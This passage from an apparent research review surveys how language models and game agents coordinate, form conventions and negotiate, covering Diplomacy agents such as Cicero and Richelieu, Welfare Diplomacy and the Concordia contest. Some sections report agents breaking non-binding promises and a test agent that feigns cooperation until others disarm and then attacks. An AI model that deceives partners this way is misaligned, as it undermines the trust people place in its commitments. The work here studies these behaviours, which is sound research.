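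### Comparing language models with people

The coordination index measures how well a group matches. It is the chance that two randomly chosen players picked the same option. If m of the n players chose an option, the first player drawn chose it with probability m/n, and the second then chose it with probability (m − 1)/(n − 1). Adding up the options gives:

coordination index = sum over options of m(m − 1) / (n(n − 1))

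Suppose ten players split 7, 1, 1, 1 over four options. The popular option contributes 7 × 6 = 42 and the others contribute nothing, so the index is 42/90, or 0.47. Random choice would give 0.25 on average. Schelling's heads-or-tails answers give (36 × 35 + 6 × 5) / (42 × 41), or 0.75, compared with 0.5 for random choice. To compare questions with different numbers of options, researchers multiply the index by the number of options. Random choice then scores about 1, and the ten players score 1.87 out of a possible 4.

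Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The instructions were to choose any answer ("pick"), to say what a partner would choose ("guess"), or to choose the same answer as a partner ("coordinate"). Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in three random orders. The table gives average normalised scores for people and for two families of models, each scored within its own family. In the last two columns, the prompt also placed the model in the relevant city, with an instruction to consider what someone from there would want.

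| City and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen | Llama, culture prompt | Qwen, culture prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 2.34 | 2.98 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.00 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 | 2.59 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 | 2.48 | 2.47 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 | 2.47 | 2.58 |
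| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

People asked only to "pick" followed their own tastes and matched only slightly more often than chance. When they had a reason to match, their scores rose sharply. The models' scores changed much less and were well above chance even under "pick", so much of their agreement seems to come from being alike rather than from thinking about a partner. Like agreement in self-play, this is less useful with strangers. When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from three families, the mixture did clearly worse than people in Nottingham under "guess" and "coordinate", but was competitive with people in Amsterdam.

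On some questions, the models missed the answer people favored. Asked to choose among Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening, people who were trying to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. With the culture prompt, nearly all the models' answers were Saturday night, and they scored 4.74 out of 5 under "coordinate". Offered champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing, people settled on money, but the models most often chose chocolate. From a list of years, people tended to choose 2000. The models frequently chose 1979 because it was the only prime number, which would be a good focal point for a group of mathematicians.

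Aharon and colleagues ran two of OpenAI's downloadable GPT-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort. More reasoning did not reliably improve scores and sometimes lowered them. The larger model often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option on the list, although the order was random and a partner might see a different one. With high effort and the culture prompt, it often chose 1978 from the list of years because the football club Nottingham Forest won the league that year. Most people who were trying to match had chosen 2000.

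### Agreeing with one another and agreeing with people

Models with a high coordination index among themselves may still fail to match people. When people tried to pick the same option from Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, they favoured Florida. The culture prompt did not help the models here. A different prompt, which recommended the option least like the others, led them to choose Ontario, the only one in Canada, almost every time. Their score under "coordinate" was 2.86, close to people's 2.88. But a person who chose Florida would have won nothing with a model that chose Ontario.

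Aharon and colleagues came closer to testing this by mixing people's answers with answers from the larger GPT-oss model. Under the ordinary "coordinate" prompt, the mixture's normalised index was 0.54 lower than that of people alone in Amsterdam and 0.87 lower in Nottingham. About half the pairs in the mixture contain two people or two copies of the model, so the gap for pairs of one person and one model could be about twice as large. With the culture prompt, the mixture's gap shrank to 0.09 in Amsterdam and 0.49 in Nottingham.

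The culture prompts also described the partner as a person from the city, whereas the ordinary "guess" and "coordinate" prompts described it as another language model. Part of the improvement may therefore come from knowing whom to match, which is reasonable information to give a system that will work with people. The mixture results support the idea that general knowledge from text can substitute for precedent, because the model had no record of earlier rounds with these people. They also show how incomplete that substitute can be, even for everyday questions in an English city.

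In another experiment, models predicted where searchers had found 65 missing hikers, using a map of the terrain around the place where the search began. Prompts about human movement and landmarks made little difference overall, and the best one reduced the average error by 11 metres. In the 36 cases where GPT-5.5 classified the hiker's final location as salient, such as a trail junction or lakeshore, that prompt reduced the error from 2,580 to 2,410 metres. But GPT-5.5 classified the locations using a map that showed where the hiker was, so a rescue team could not have sorted the cases this way before finding the hiker.

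### Dividing things without discussion

The Bargaining Table game adds a conflict of interest. Two players, blue and orange, each have a square on a nine-by-nine board scattered with disks of different values. Without communicating, each player assigns every disk to blue or orange. If they agree on who gets a disk, that player gains its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of its value. For a disk worth 3 points, one player gains 3 and the other nothing if they agree, and each loses 0.6 if they don't. Every division they agree on is an equilibrium, so five disks allow 2⁵ = 32 equilibria.

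The layout of the board, but not the payoffs, suggests giving each disk to the nearer player. Aharon and colleagues compared this rule with other strategies, using university students' recorded choices as the orange player's choices. The table gives total payoffs across the games.

| Blue player | Blue's payoff | Orange's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
| Gives each disk to the nearer player | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |
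| Claims every disk | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |
| GPT-oss | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 |

GPT-oss got better results for both sides than the students got with one another, and it behaved much like the nearest-player rule. The larger version avoided disputed disks better than the smaller one, but extra reasoning again did not help. Telling the larger model to maximise its own payoff slightly lowered that payoff, from 28.5 to 27.3.

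A player who claimed everything did even better against these students, because they often gave way. But if both players claim everything, each ends up with −20.8. The focal point can help them avoid this, but each is still tempted to claim everything. It also works only if both players see the same board and treat distance as a reason for deciding who claims what. Two companies dividing inspection duties may have no equally visible feature to coordinate on.

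### How a group makes its own precedent

If no option stands out at first, a group can make one stand out by interacting repeatedly. Two members happen to match, each tries the same choice with someone else, and after enough encounters everyone expects it. Researchers study this process with the naming game, in which players try to give an object the same name. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran the game with groups of 24 agents, all copies of the same language model, in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*.

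In each interaction, the program drew two agents at random and asked each to choose one of ten letters. If their choices matched, each agent gained 100 points; otherwise, each lost 50. Each agent saw only its last five interactions, including both agents' choices and its own score. The prompt did not mention a larger group, and agents received no reward for agreement across it. The program also shuffled the list of letters for each agent every time, so agents could not coordinate by always choosing the first letter.

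The researchers tested three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Groups of each model settled on a single letter, and all but those using the oldest model, Llama 2, did so by the fifteenth round of play across the population. Groups of 200 also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters. In a version with two letters, a Llama 3.1 agent repeated its choice 99.4% of the time after a successful first interaction and switched 97.3% of the time after a failure.

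Researchers dispute whether this counts as coordination without examples. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, showed the rules to 14 models and asked what they resembled. Most identified a coordination game and answered that players should repeat a successful choice. The agents might therefore be reproducing published experiments, and Barrie and Törnberg suggest testing this with a completely new game. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that recognising the game does not let an agent predict which letter will win. They also found that every model they asked answered as if it had a single partner. If agents had rigidly kept the first letter that worked, different pairs would have stuck with different letters and the group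 would never have agreed.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested 12 open models, ten of which reliably formed conventions. At first, every agent saw the names in the same order. When each agent saw its own shuffled list, seven of the eight models tested still agreed in every run, but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. Bin Tareaf concludes that the conventions formed mainly because copies of a model lean towards the same names, and that the agents did negotiate once shuffling had disrupted this. An apparently new convention is therefore partly a focal point that the copies already shared. Presenting the agents' persona as a table instead of a sentence also stopped one model from forming conventions at all.

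The agents produced a precedent nobody had given them, even if they knew this type of game. But unlike companies negotiating a first agreement, they could fail many times with little consequence and had no stake in which letter they settled on. Companies could still build expectations through smaller arrangements, such as a common format for incident reports, before attempting a larger one.

### Which convention wins, and how long it lasts

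Although the payoffs were the same for every letter, groups settled on some letters much more often than others. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced how this happened in a group of Llama 3.1 agents choosing between Q and M. Before it had any memory of past interactions, an agent chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. By its third interaction, it chose M 56.3% of the time. Agents that had failed twice, playing M and then Q, went back to M 85% of the time, but those that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Small differences like this accumulate as agents interact, so a developer who tested one agent at the start would see no bias but could still get a group that favours M.

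In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) examined 11 pairs of words and found that interaction could strengthen, create or reverse an individual preference. To study very large groups, they simulated agents using choice probabilities taken from the models. Above a certain size, which ranged from two agents to about 10,000, a group that reached agreement always settled on the same word. Groups of Qwen and Phi agents chose "her" over "his", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents chose "his". Two companies whose agents each formed a convention internally could therefore have conventions that clash.

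*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that an outcome is not a true norm if it is the same in every run. This fits Lewis's idea that a convention is arbitrary. The distinction may not matter much for coordination within the group. It matters more to anyone hoping that agents will find a rule acceptable to outsiders, since a large group may settle on whatever its model already tended to favour.

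Once a group had agreed, Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other name. In experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% had been enough to overturn a convention. Among the language models, the share needed ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker name without outside pressure. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) found that the share needed also depends on the direction of change. In one DeepSeek population, 3% could move the group from one convention to another, but moving it back took more than 63%.

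## Negotiating in Diplomacy, with and without human examples

Players have little to negotiate in most of the games discussed so far. Diplomacy, a board game set in Europe before the First World War, is closer to talks between states because players need allies whose interests differ from their own. It also suits a test of precedent, because researchers have built agents that learned from human games, agents that learned only from self-play, and agents based on general-purpose language models that nobody had trained on the game.

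### Seven powers and no binding promises

Each of the seven players controls a European power, which starts with three or four armies and fleets. A player wins by controlling 18 of the map's 34 supply centers. Each turn, the players talk privately in pairs, then reveal their orders all at once. Promises are not binding, so a player can agree to one thing and order another.

A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring area, carry an army across water, or support another unit, including another player's. Equal forces block each other, so an attack usually needs support. Support counts only if it names the exact move the other unit makes. Suppose France and Germany both want to push a third power out of Belgium. Either can attack while the other supports, but the attacker keeps the territory. If both attack or both support, the plan fails. This resembles the second restaurant game,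 with the added risk that the supporter attacks somewhere else instead.

When a game ends in a draw, researchers often score each player by squaring their number of centers and dividing by the sum of everyone's squares. Players who finish with 17, 10 and 7 centers score 66%, 23% and 11%. Seven equally good players average one seventh each, or 14.3%.

### Learning from self-play alone

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA without any human games. It plays the no-press version, in which players cannot talk and can signal only through their moves. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders, too many to compare, so DORA considers only a shortlist. One neural network proposes orders for every player, another estimates the value of the resulting positions, and DORA computes an approximate equilibrium among the shortlisted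 orders. During training, it also tried small changes to those orders and kept the ones that did better.

DORA first played a two-player version, France against Austria. It averaged 87% in 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck, and won all 13 of its games as Austria. The seven-player results were very different. The table shows results for one copy of an agent playing against six copies of another. DipNet and SearchBot are older agents built from human games. The "human-start agent" began with networks trained on human games and improved through self-play.

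| One copy of | Six copies of | Score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| Human-start agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-start agent | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA scored a little below an equal share when it played against six SearchBots, but a SearchBot playing against six DORAs was nearly eliminated. Each agent did badly when outnumbered by the other, so neither is simply stronger. DORA also did badly against a DORA from another training run, much as separately trained Hanabi agents failed when they played together.

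In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy won't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. That guarantee disappears with Diplomacy's seven players, because an equilibrium strategy is then a best reply only if the others play their parts of the same equilibrium. For example, if six players expect the northern of two allies to attack and the southern one to support, a seventh who learned the reverse will attack without support when in the south and offer support that nobody uses when in the north.

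### Keeping play close to human habits

A program that only imitates people copies their mistakes, and one that only plans may ignore their conventions. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined imitation with planning in a method called piKL. A network trained on human games first estimates τ(a), how often people would choose move a in the current position. Write u(a) for the expected value of the move and π(a) for the probability that the program gives it. The program chooses π to

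maximise Σ π(a) u(a) − λ Σ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a))

The first sum is the average value of the program's play. The second measures how far that play departs from human habit. It is zero when π equals τ and grows as the program favours moves that people rarely make. The number λ sets the price of departing. At the best π, shifting a little probability from one move to another gains nothing, so u(a) − λ log(π(a)/τ(a)) must be the same for every move. Solving for π gives

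π(a) proportional to τ(a) · exp(u(a)/λ)

Suppose people choose the first of two moves 80% of the time, even though the first is worth 1 and the second is worth 2. At λ = 10, the first move gets a weight of 0.8 × e^0.1 = 0.884 and the second gets 0.2 × e^0.2 = 0.244. The first move's probability is then 0.884/1.128, or 0.78. The last column repeats the calculation for a program that has no record of what people do and so has to treat both moves as equally common.

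| λ | Probability of the first move, human frequencies 0.8 and 0.2 | Probability of the first move, no human record |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.00005 |

Without a record of human choices, the formula reduces to an older economic model in which people make mistakes, but make worse ones less often. This model still gives a usable prediction. At λ = 1, though, adding the record raises the first move's probability from 0.27 to 0.60. For a pact that nobody has negotiated before, there are no past choices from which to estimate τ directly.

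In Diplomacy the value of a move depends on what the other players do, so piKL repeats the calculation for every player, each time using the others' latest predicted play. Jacob and colleagues found that with λ at 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as accurately as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ at 0.001, which keeps its play only loosely tied to human play, it outscored planning without an anchor and predicted human orders better. DORA, for comparison, predicted only 29.1% of human orders.

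Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues then kept the anchor in place during self-play to train an agent called Diplodocus, described in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022). Diplodocus assumes that other players vary in how closely they follow habit, but uses a low λ for its own moves, so it can anticipate human conventions without copying human errors. Agents that started from human imitation and then trained by ordinary self-play drifted away from human play as training went on. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) uses a fixed human anchor in Hanabi to prevent the same drift.

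A tournament of 200 no-press games tested Diplodocus and DORA with people. Each game had one agent and six humans, drawn from 62 players ranging from beginners to experts. Two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27% and 26%, ranking first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. Both Diplodocus scores have a standard error of four points, so the tournament does not prove that the agent beats the best humans. Three expert players also reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and each chose a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

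DORA's 13% is close to par, so human examples made the difference in this tournament between an average player and a leading one. An agent can coordinate badly and still get an average result in Diplomacy because good tactics count for a lot.

### How Cicero plans what to say

Learning from self-play alone looks even less promising when players can talk. Two copies of an agent could invent a private code, and they would have no reason to arrive at English. Meta's agent Cicero, which Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), therefore relies heavily on human examples. Its builders had records of 125,261 online games, 40,408 of which included dialogue. They further trained a language model, already trained on internet text, on the 12.9 million messages from those games.

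A model that only imitates messages may propose moves that are illegal or unwise. The researchers gave their language model a second input, called an intent, a set of planned moves for the sender and the recipient. Human messages aren't labeled with intents, so another model labeled them by predicting what both players would do if the conversation stopped there. That model learned from cases in which players seemed to be telling the truth. During a game, the planning program supplies the intent, and the language model turns it into a message.

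Planning begins with the habit term τ from the formula above, which now also depends on the conversation. A promise of support makes that support more likely, because people who write such messages often follow through. Cicero's planning accounts for the temptation to break a promise through the value term, without a separate lie detector. Suppose players who make a certain promise keep it 90% of the time, but in this position keeping it is worth 1 and breaking it is worth 2. At λ = 0.5, the formula gives the promise only a 55% chance of being kept.

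Cicero makes such predictions for every other player and chooses its own best reply, with a slight preference for moves that fit its messages. When writing to a player, it considers the moves that player would probably accept and picks the one that helps Cicero most. It repeats this process whenever it sends or receives a message. In one example, Cicero, playing France, had asked England to end a fight. When England agreed, Cicero predicted a retreat with 85% probability and pulled its own fleet back. When England replied angrily, it predicted an attack with about 90% probability and kept its defences. When England agreed on condition that Cicero leave two territories, Cicero kept them because leaving would have exposed it.

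Filters then remove faulty messages before Cicero sends them. The researchers tested the parts separately, mostly on small samples.

| Part | Result |
|---|---|
| Labels for the intent behind a message | 97% matched the message, against 77% for a simpler method |
| Messages written from the board and the intent | 93% fitted the plan, against 76% for a model given neither |
| Filter for nonsense | Caught 83% of nonsensical messages |
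| Filter for messages that contradict the intent | Caught 65% of them |
| Filter for messages that would hurt Cicero's position | Experts preferred the accepted message to the rejected one 62% of the time |

Cicero joined an online league anonymously and played 40 games with 82 people, who had five minutes to negotiate each turn. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. No messages during the games indicated that the players thought they were facing a machine.

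Cicero did very well with new partners in the league, but its data already covered the rules, the map and the ways people talk about them. Its builders also note that Cicero considered dialogue only in terms of moves in the current turn and did not model how a message might affect a relationship later in the game, a limit that matters for lasting agreements.

### How much the talking helped

A high score doesn't show whether Cicero won by persuading people or by moving its pieces well. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They ran 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero, and a copy won 20 of the games. The copies held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally skilled.

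In another 180 games, every player was Cicero, but only three of the seven could send messages. Some groups of three had full language, some could send only messages about moves, and some sent random messages from old games. The best condition added an estimated 0.2 supply centers compared with random messages, and the true effect could easily be zero. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. This is good evidence that much of Cicero's success comes from tactics. It is weaker evidence about how much messages matter in games with people, because copies of one agent already predict one another well and have less need to talk.

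The researchers measured persuasion more directly in the games with people. Before each round of talks, players entered the moves they planned to make. An attempt to persuade counted as successful if the recipient's final orders included a suggested move that was not in the original plan. People succeeded with other people in 21.1% of attempts, and Cicero succeeded with people in 10.9%. Both made such attempts in about 8% of their messages.

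Cicero was also more reliable than people believed. The researchers' software flagged a broken commitment in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, compared with 1.5% of people's messages to one another. Only about half the cases it flagged were real, but it applied the same test to both. People nevertheless suspected a lie in 14.4% of Cicero's messages and only 7.1% of other people's. By their own account, they also lied to Cicero more often, in 273 of about 5,150 messages, compared with 45 of about 2,280 to other people.

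Unlike the league players, these participants knew that some of their opponents were machines, and they became good at telling which. This may explain part of the distrust. If so, negotiating agents that have to disclose that they are machines may be less persuasive than Cicero's league results suggest. This would presumably include agents working for a company or a government.

Messages seem to matter when people play each other. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label eight tactics in human games, such as discussing moves, building rapport and apologising. Players who used any of these tactics more often tended to gain more supply centers. The correlations were modest, at most 0.24, and they don't show whether the tactics or the gains came first, since a player who is doing well has more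 allies to write to.

Cicero's skill can help people even when they do the negotiating themselves. In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) turned Cicero into an adviser and tested it in 12 games with 41 players. Novices who barely knew the rules played at about the level of veterans when they received advice on both moves and messages. They accepted 32.6% of the suggested moves but only 6.3% of the suggested messages, and advice on messages alone slightly lowered players' results. The experiment was small, but Cicero seems to have helped mostly by analyzing the position, while players mostly wrote their own messages.

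### Language models with no Diplomacy training

The human records behind Cicero took years to accumulate, and negotiators in a new field won't have anything like them. *Richelieu* (Guan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a general language model, usually GPT-4, which is given the rules, the map, some advice about the game and a goal. Each turn, the model follows fixed steps. It judges who is a friend or an enemy and what each player wants, sets a short-term aim, compares that aim with similar situations stored in its memory, negotiates, and gives its orders. During negotiation, it must also consider whether the other player is lying and what that player really intends.

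Richelieu builds its memory from games in which it controls all seven powers. This self-play doesn't change the language model; it only adds a record of past situations, with a rating of how each plan turned out. Because the model already writes English and continues to, it avoids the private codes of ordinary self-play.

In games where Richelieu and Cicero shared the seven seats, Richelieu won 6.8% of the time per seat and Cicero 6.0%. When Cicero had the extra seat, the rates were 6.7% and 6.1%. Most games ended in draws. If each comparison used the 1,000 games that Guan and colleagues say is typical, the 0.8-point gap is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 0.6 points. It is safer to say that Richelieu matched Cicero than that Richelieu won. A match is still notable for an agent with no human game data, but the opponents were programs, so the result is only indirect evidence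 about playing with people.

The researchers also removed parts of the agent to see what each contributed. These results are from games in which the agent played three seats and Cicero played the other four. A power counts as defeated if it loses all its centers or if another power wins the game.

| Version of the agent | Won | Defeated |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.4% | 94.6% |
| With judgments about other players | 0.7% | 87.5% |
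| With short-term aims as well | 3.3% | 65.3% |
| With negotiation steps as well | 3.8% | 57.3% |
| With memory as well | 5.2% | 48.7% |
| With self-play as well | 6.7% | 44.4% |

Setting short-term aims brought the largest gain in wins, and the negotiation steps brought one of the smallest. As with Cicero, planning seems to have mattered more than negotiation.

Later work made such experiments easier to run. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), Duffy, Paech and colleagues improved the written description of the board until a model with 24 billion parameters, small by current standards, could reliably finish full games without special training. Larger models played best. *DipLLM* (2025) instead fine-tunes a language model for the no-press version of the game. Li and colleagues found that language models' negotiating style differs from people's, and that further training on human games reduces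 the difference.

### Does reading about the game count as precedent?

Richelieu did not learn from human games, but its language model had learned from a large part of the web. People have played Diplomacy since 1959, and they have named its openings, such as the Lepanto and the Hedgehog, and discussed its strategy on forums. A model trained on such text has precedents for the game, even if nobody chose the text for that reason. This kind of contamination affects many tests of language agents.

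These precedents were evidently not enough by themselves, since the language model alone won only 0.4% of the time. A planning procedure and a record of its own practice improved its results. But the designers who wrote the procedure knew the game and supplied advice about it. Richelieu therefore shows that an agent can negotiate without a database of past negotiations when the kind of negotiation is well known, but it doesn't show what would happen with a new kind.

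Changing the rules gives a better test. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) keeps the map and the moves but changes the goal. Each year, players earn points equal to their supply centers minus their military units, so a power with five centers and two units earns three. The game ends after a fixed number of years, and each player tries to earn as many points as possible, whatever the others earn. Everyone can gain by disarming, but a disarmed power can easily lose its centers to others. When the researchers introduced the game, it had no community of skilled players and so no body of human play to imitate.

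The researchers also proved that disarmament can be stable in a simplified version of the game with at least six players. Each player takes one neutral center, and all disband their units in an agreed year. If anyone breaks the plan, the others seize that player's centers as punishment. No player gains by deviating alone, except when the agreed year is two years before the end, which leaves too little time for punishment. Disarming earlier makes everyone better off, but it relies more on the threat of punishment because a cheater has time to rearm.

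Language models then played the full version from written rules, with no training on it. Each group's score was the product of its players' average yearly points, so high averages for some players could not make up for near-zero averages for others. Groups of GPT-4 agents scored highest, and groups of Claude 2.0 agents also did better than random play. Many of the other models did no better than random play, or did worse. In separate games, agents took far fewer centers from one another under the new rules than under the standard ones.

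The models had read about Diplomacy and about disarmament, but not about this combination, so GPT-4's success is some evidence that general knowledge can carry over to changed payoffs. However, each group consisted of copies of one model, and the researchers ran only five games per condition. The cooperation was also fragile. The researchers built an agent that played like the others until the others had largely disarmed, then switched to a program trained on standard no-press Diplomacy and began taking centers. A single such agent could profit at the group's expense. The GPT-4 agents kept attributing peaceful motives to it long after its attacks began, and they failed to organise the punishment on which the proof depends.

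## How language agents handle unfamiliar bargaining and group dilemmas

*Welfare Diplomacy* changed the payoffs of one board game. The Concordia Contest, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, more broadly tested language agents, which are language models set up to observe, remember and act over many steps. The organisers placed them in social situations whose details and characters the agents' designers had not seen. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest and its results.

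### How the Concordia Contest worked

Every team in the contest used Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model, without training it. The teams wrote code around the model to manage its memory, do arithmetic and select its prompts before each action. A separate program, the game master, processed the actions that agents proposed in plain English and determined what happened next.

The organisers could vary the rules of a situation and the other characters in it independently. In "resident" tests, copies of the submitted agent formed the majority and the organisers' characters the minority. These tests show whether an agent keeps cooperating when a few characters are selfish. In "visitor" tests, the submitted agent was in the minority and had to notice how the others behaved and fit in with them. There were five settings.

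| Setting | What the characters do | Where their interests conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Pub Coordination | Friends choose where to spend the evening, and pubs sometimes close unexpectedly | Each has a favourite pub |
| Haggling | Merchants bargain over the price of fruit | Each wants a better price but needs the other to accept it |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers decide each day whether to strike for higher wages | A worker who stays on the job keeps earning while others strike |
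| State Formation | Elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders | Each elder also has to satisfy people at home |
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then play small games such as the prisoner's dilemma | A contestant can gain by breaking an agreement |

A total of 197 people took part, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. Teams could practise on public scenarios before the organisers ran their agents on 14 held-out ones. Smith and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 0 was the lowest possible in a scenario and 1 the highest. The average agent scored 0.426, which is a position on that scale, not a success rate. Averages varied widely between scenarios, approaching 0.9 in one. Only five agents did clearly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent. Scores fell by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following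 conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion.

### Why the scores were low

A lack of precedent seems a weak explanation for the low scores, because the partners were new but the tasks were only slightly so, much like the rearranged kitchens in Overcooked. The held-out scenarios kept the five settings that contestants had practised on and changed only the time, the place, the number of players and the other characters. Gemma 2 had also presumably been trained on a good deal of text about haggling and strikes.

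Overfitting, which means tuning a system so closely to its practice cases that it does worse on others, is a more likely cause. Several participants reported that their agents scored markedly higher in development than in evaluation. Contestants made 878 submission attempts in all and received automated scores during development, so they had many chances to keep changes that happened to suit the practice scenarios. But the practice characters were all inclined to cooperate, and the evaluation added some who were not, which could have lowered scores without any overfitting. Running an untuned agent on both sets of scenarios would show how much harder the evaluation scenarios were.

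The final round also suggests that success was narrow. In it, the five best submissions and the rational baseline played one another instead of the organisers' characters. The table shows their Elo ratings, a measure from chess in which a higher number means better results against the rest of the group.

| Agent | Rating in the first round | Rating in the final |
|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1588 | 1433 |
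| fluffyagent | 1577 | 1538 |
| SSCT_super_agent | 1566 | 1476 |
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 | 1561 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion_agent | 1562 | 1533 |
| Rational baseline | 1477 | 1459 |

The winner of the first round came last in the final, below the baseline. First and last place in the final were 128 points apart, which on the usual Elo scale means the higher-rated agent should come out ahead about 68% of the time. The five submissions had been within 26 points of one another in the first round, so some change in the order was likely, but a fall from first to last suggests that the agent's methods suited one set of partners better than another.

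A weak model could also explain much of the result. Gemma 2 sometimes produced meaningless output, and agents lost track of their goals or made selfish choices that their designers had not intended. Because every team used the same model, the contest can't show how much a better one would have helped. There seems to be no published rerun with a stronger model, so 0.426 is a poor guide to what agents can do now. *MindGames* (2026) describes a later NeurIPS contest of the same name, but that contest used different tests, so it can't show how much a better model would have helped either.

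Studies of newer models suggest that greater capability improves bargaining in some ways but not all. In simulated supply-chain talks, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that more capable models captured more of the available gains and more reliably avoided contracts that left them worse off than no deal. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave agents information about what the other side wanted. The agents understood it early and accurately but did not reliably get better deals. They responded to the other side's wishes without asking for enough of what they themselves valued in return, and opening offers heavily influenced the final terms.

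Sharing information is another weakness. *EnactToM* (2026) tests whether agents can act on what their partners do and don't know. On the hard tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 3.0% of the time when everyone shared a goal and 3.7% when agents also had private aims. Agents with a shared goal usually failed because a useful fact never reached the partner who needed it. Agents with private aims also had to decide what to keep to themselves, and some revealed their aims early enough for others to block them. OpenAI has released stronger models since, but GPT-5.4 was already far more capable than Gemma 2.

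More capable language models aren't necessarily more cooperative. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that models from different companies play competitive games in similar ways, close to the theoretical ideal, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The company that made a model explained more of the variation than its size, reasoning ability or generation. A better model in Concordia would probably have followed the plot better, but how much it cooperated might have depended on which company made it.

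### Practice against mixed opponents

Concordia's contestants could change only the code around the model. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google (2026) instead trained agents to cooperate, using varied opponents for much the same reason that fictitious co-play uses varied partners. The agents played the prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds at a time. In each round, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1.

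Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed opponent. Five random numbers set each fixed opponent's chance of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent had to work out from its opponent's moves which kind it faced. Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with one another. When the researchers removed the fixed opponents, or told agents whom they were facing, the agents ended up defecting.

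Weis and colleagues explain why agents that meet many unknown opponents learn to cooperate. Such an agent learns to adapt during a game, choosing whatever earns the most against its current opponent. That makes it open to what they call extortion. Suppose an opponent always defects after the agent defects, but cooperates 60% of the time after the agent cooperates. Constant defection then earns the agent 0 per round, while constant cooperation earns an average of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2. The agent learns to cooperate, and the opponent earns an average of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. When two agents try this on each other, each makes cooperation the better choice for the other, and both move towards it. An agent that is told whom it faces doesn't need to adapt during the game, so this pressure to cooperate doesn't arise.

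The researchers tested each step separately. They trained one agent to adapt and a second to exploit it, then had two exploiters play each other. The exploiters became more cooperative, both within games and over further training. With the less stable of the two training methods, they sometimes went back to defecting.

The more stable method chooses moves with a formula that resembles piKL, the method behind Diplodocus:

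π(a) proportional to p(a) · exp(βQ(a))

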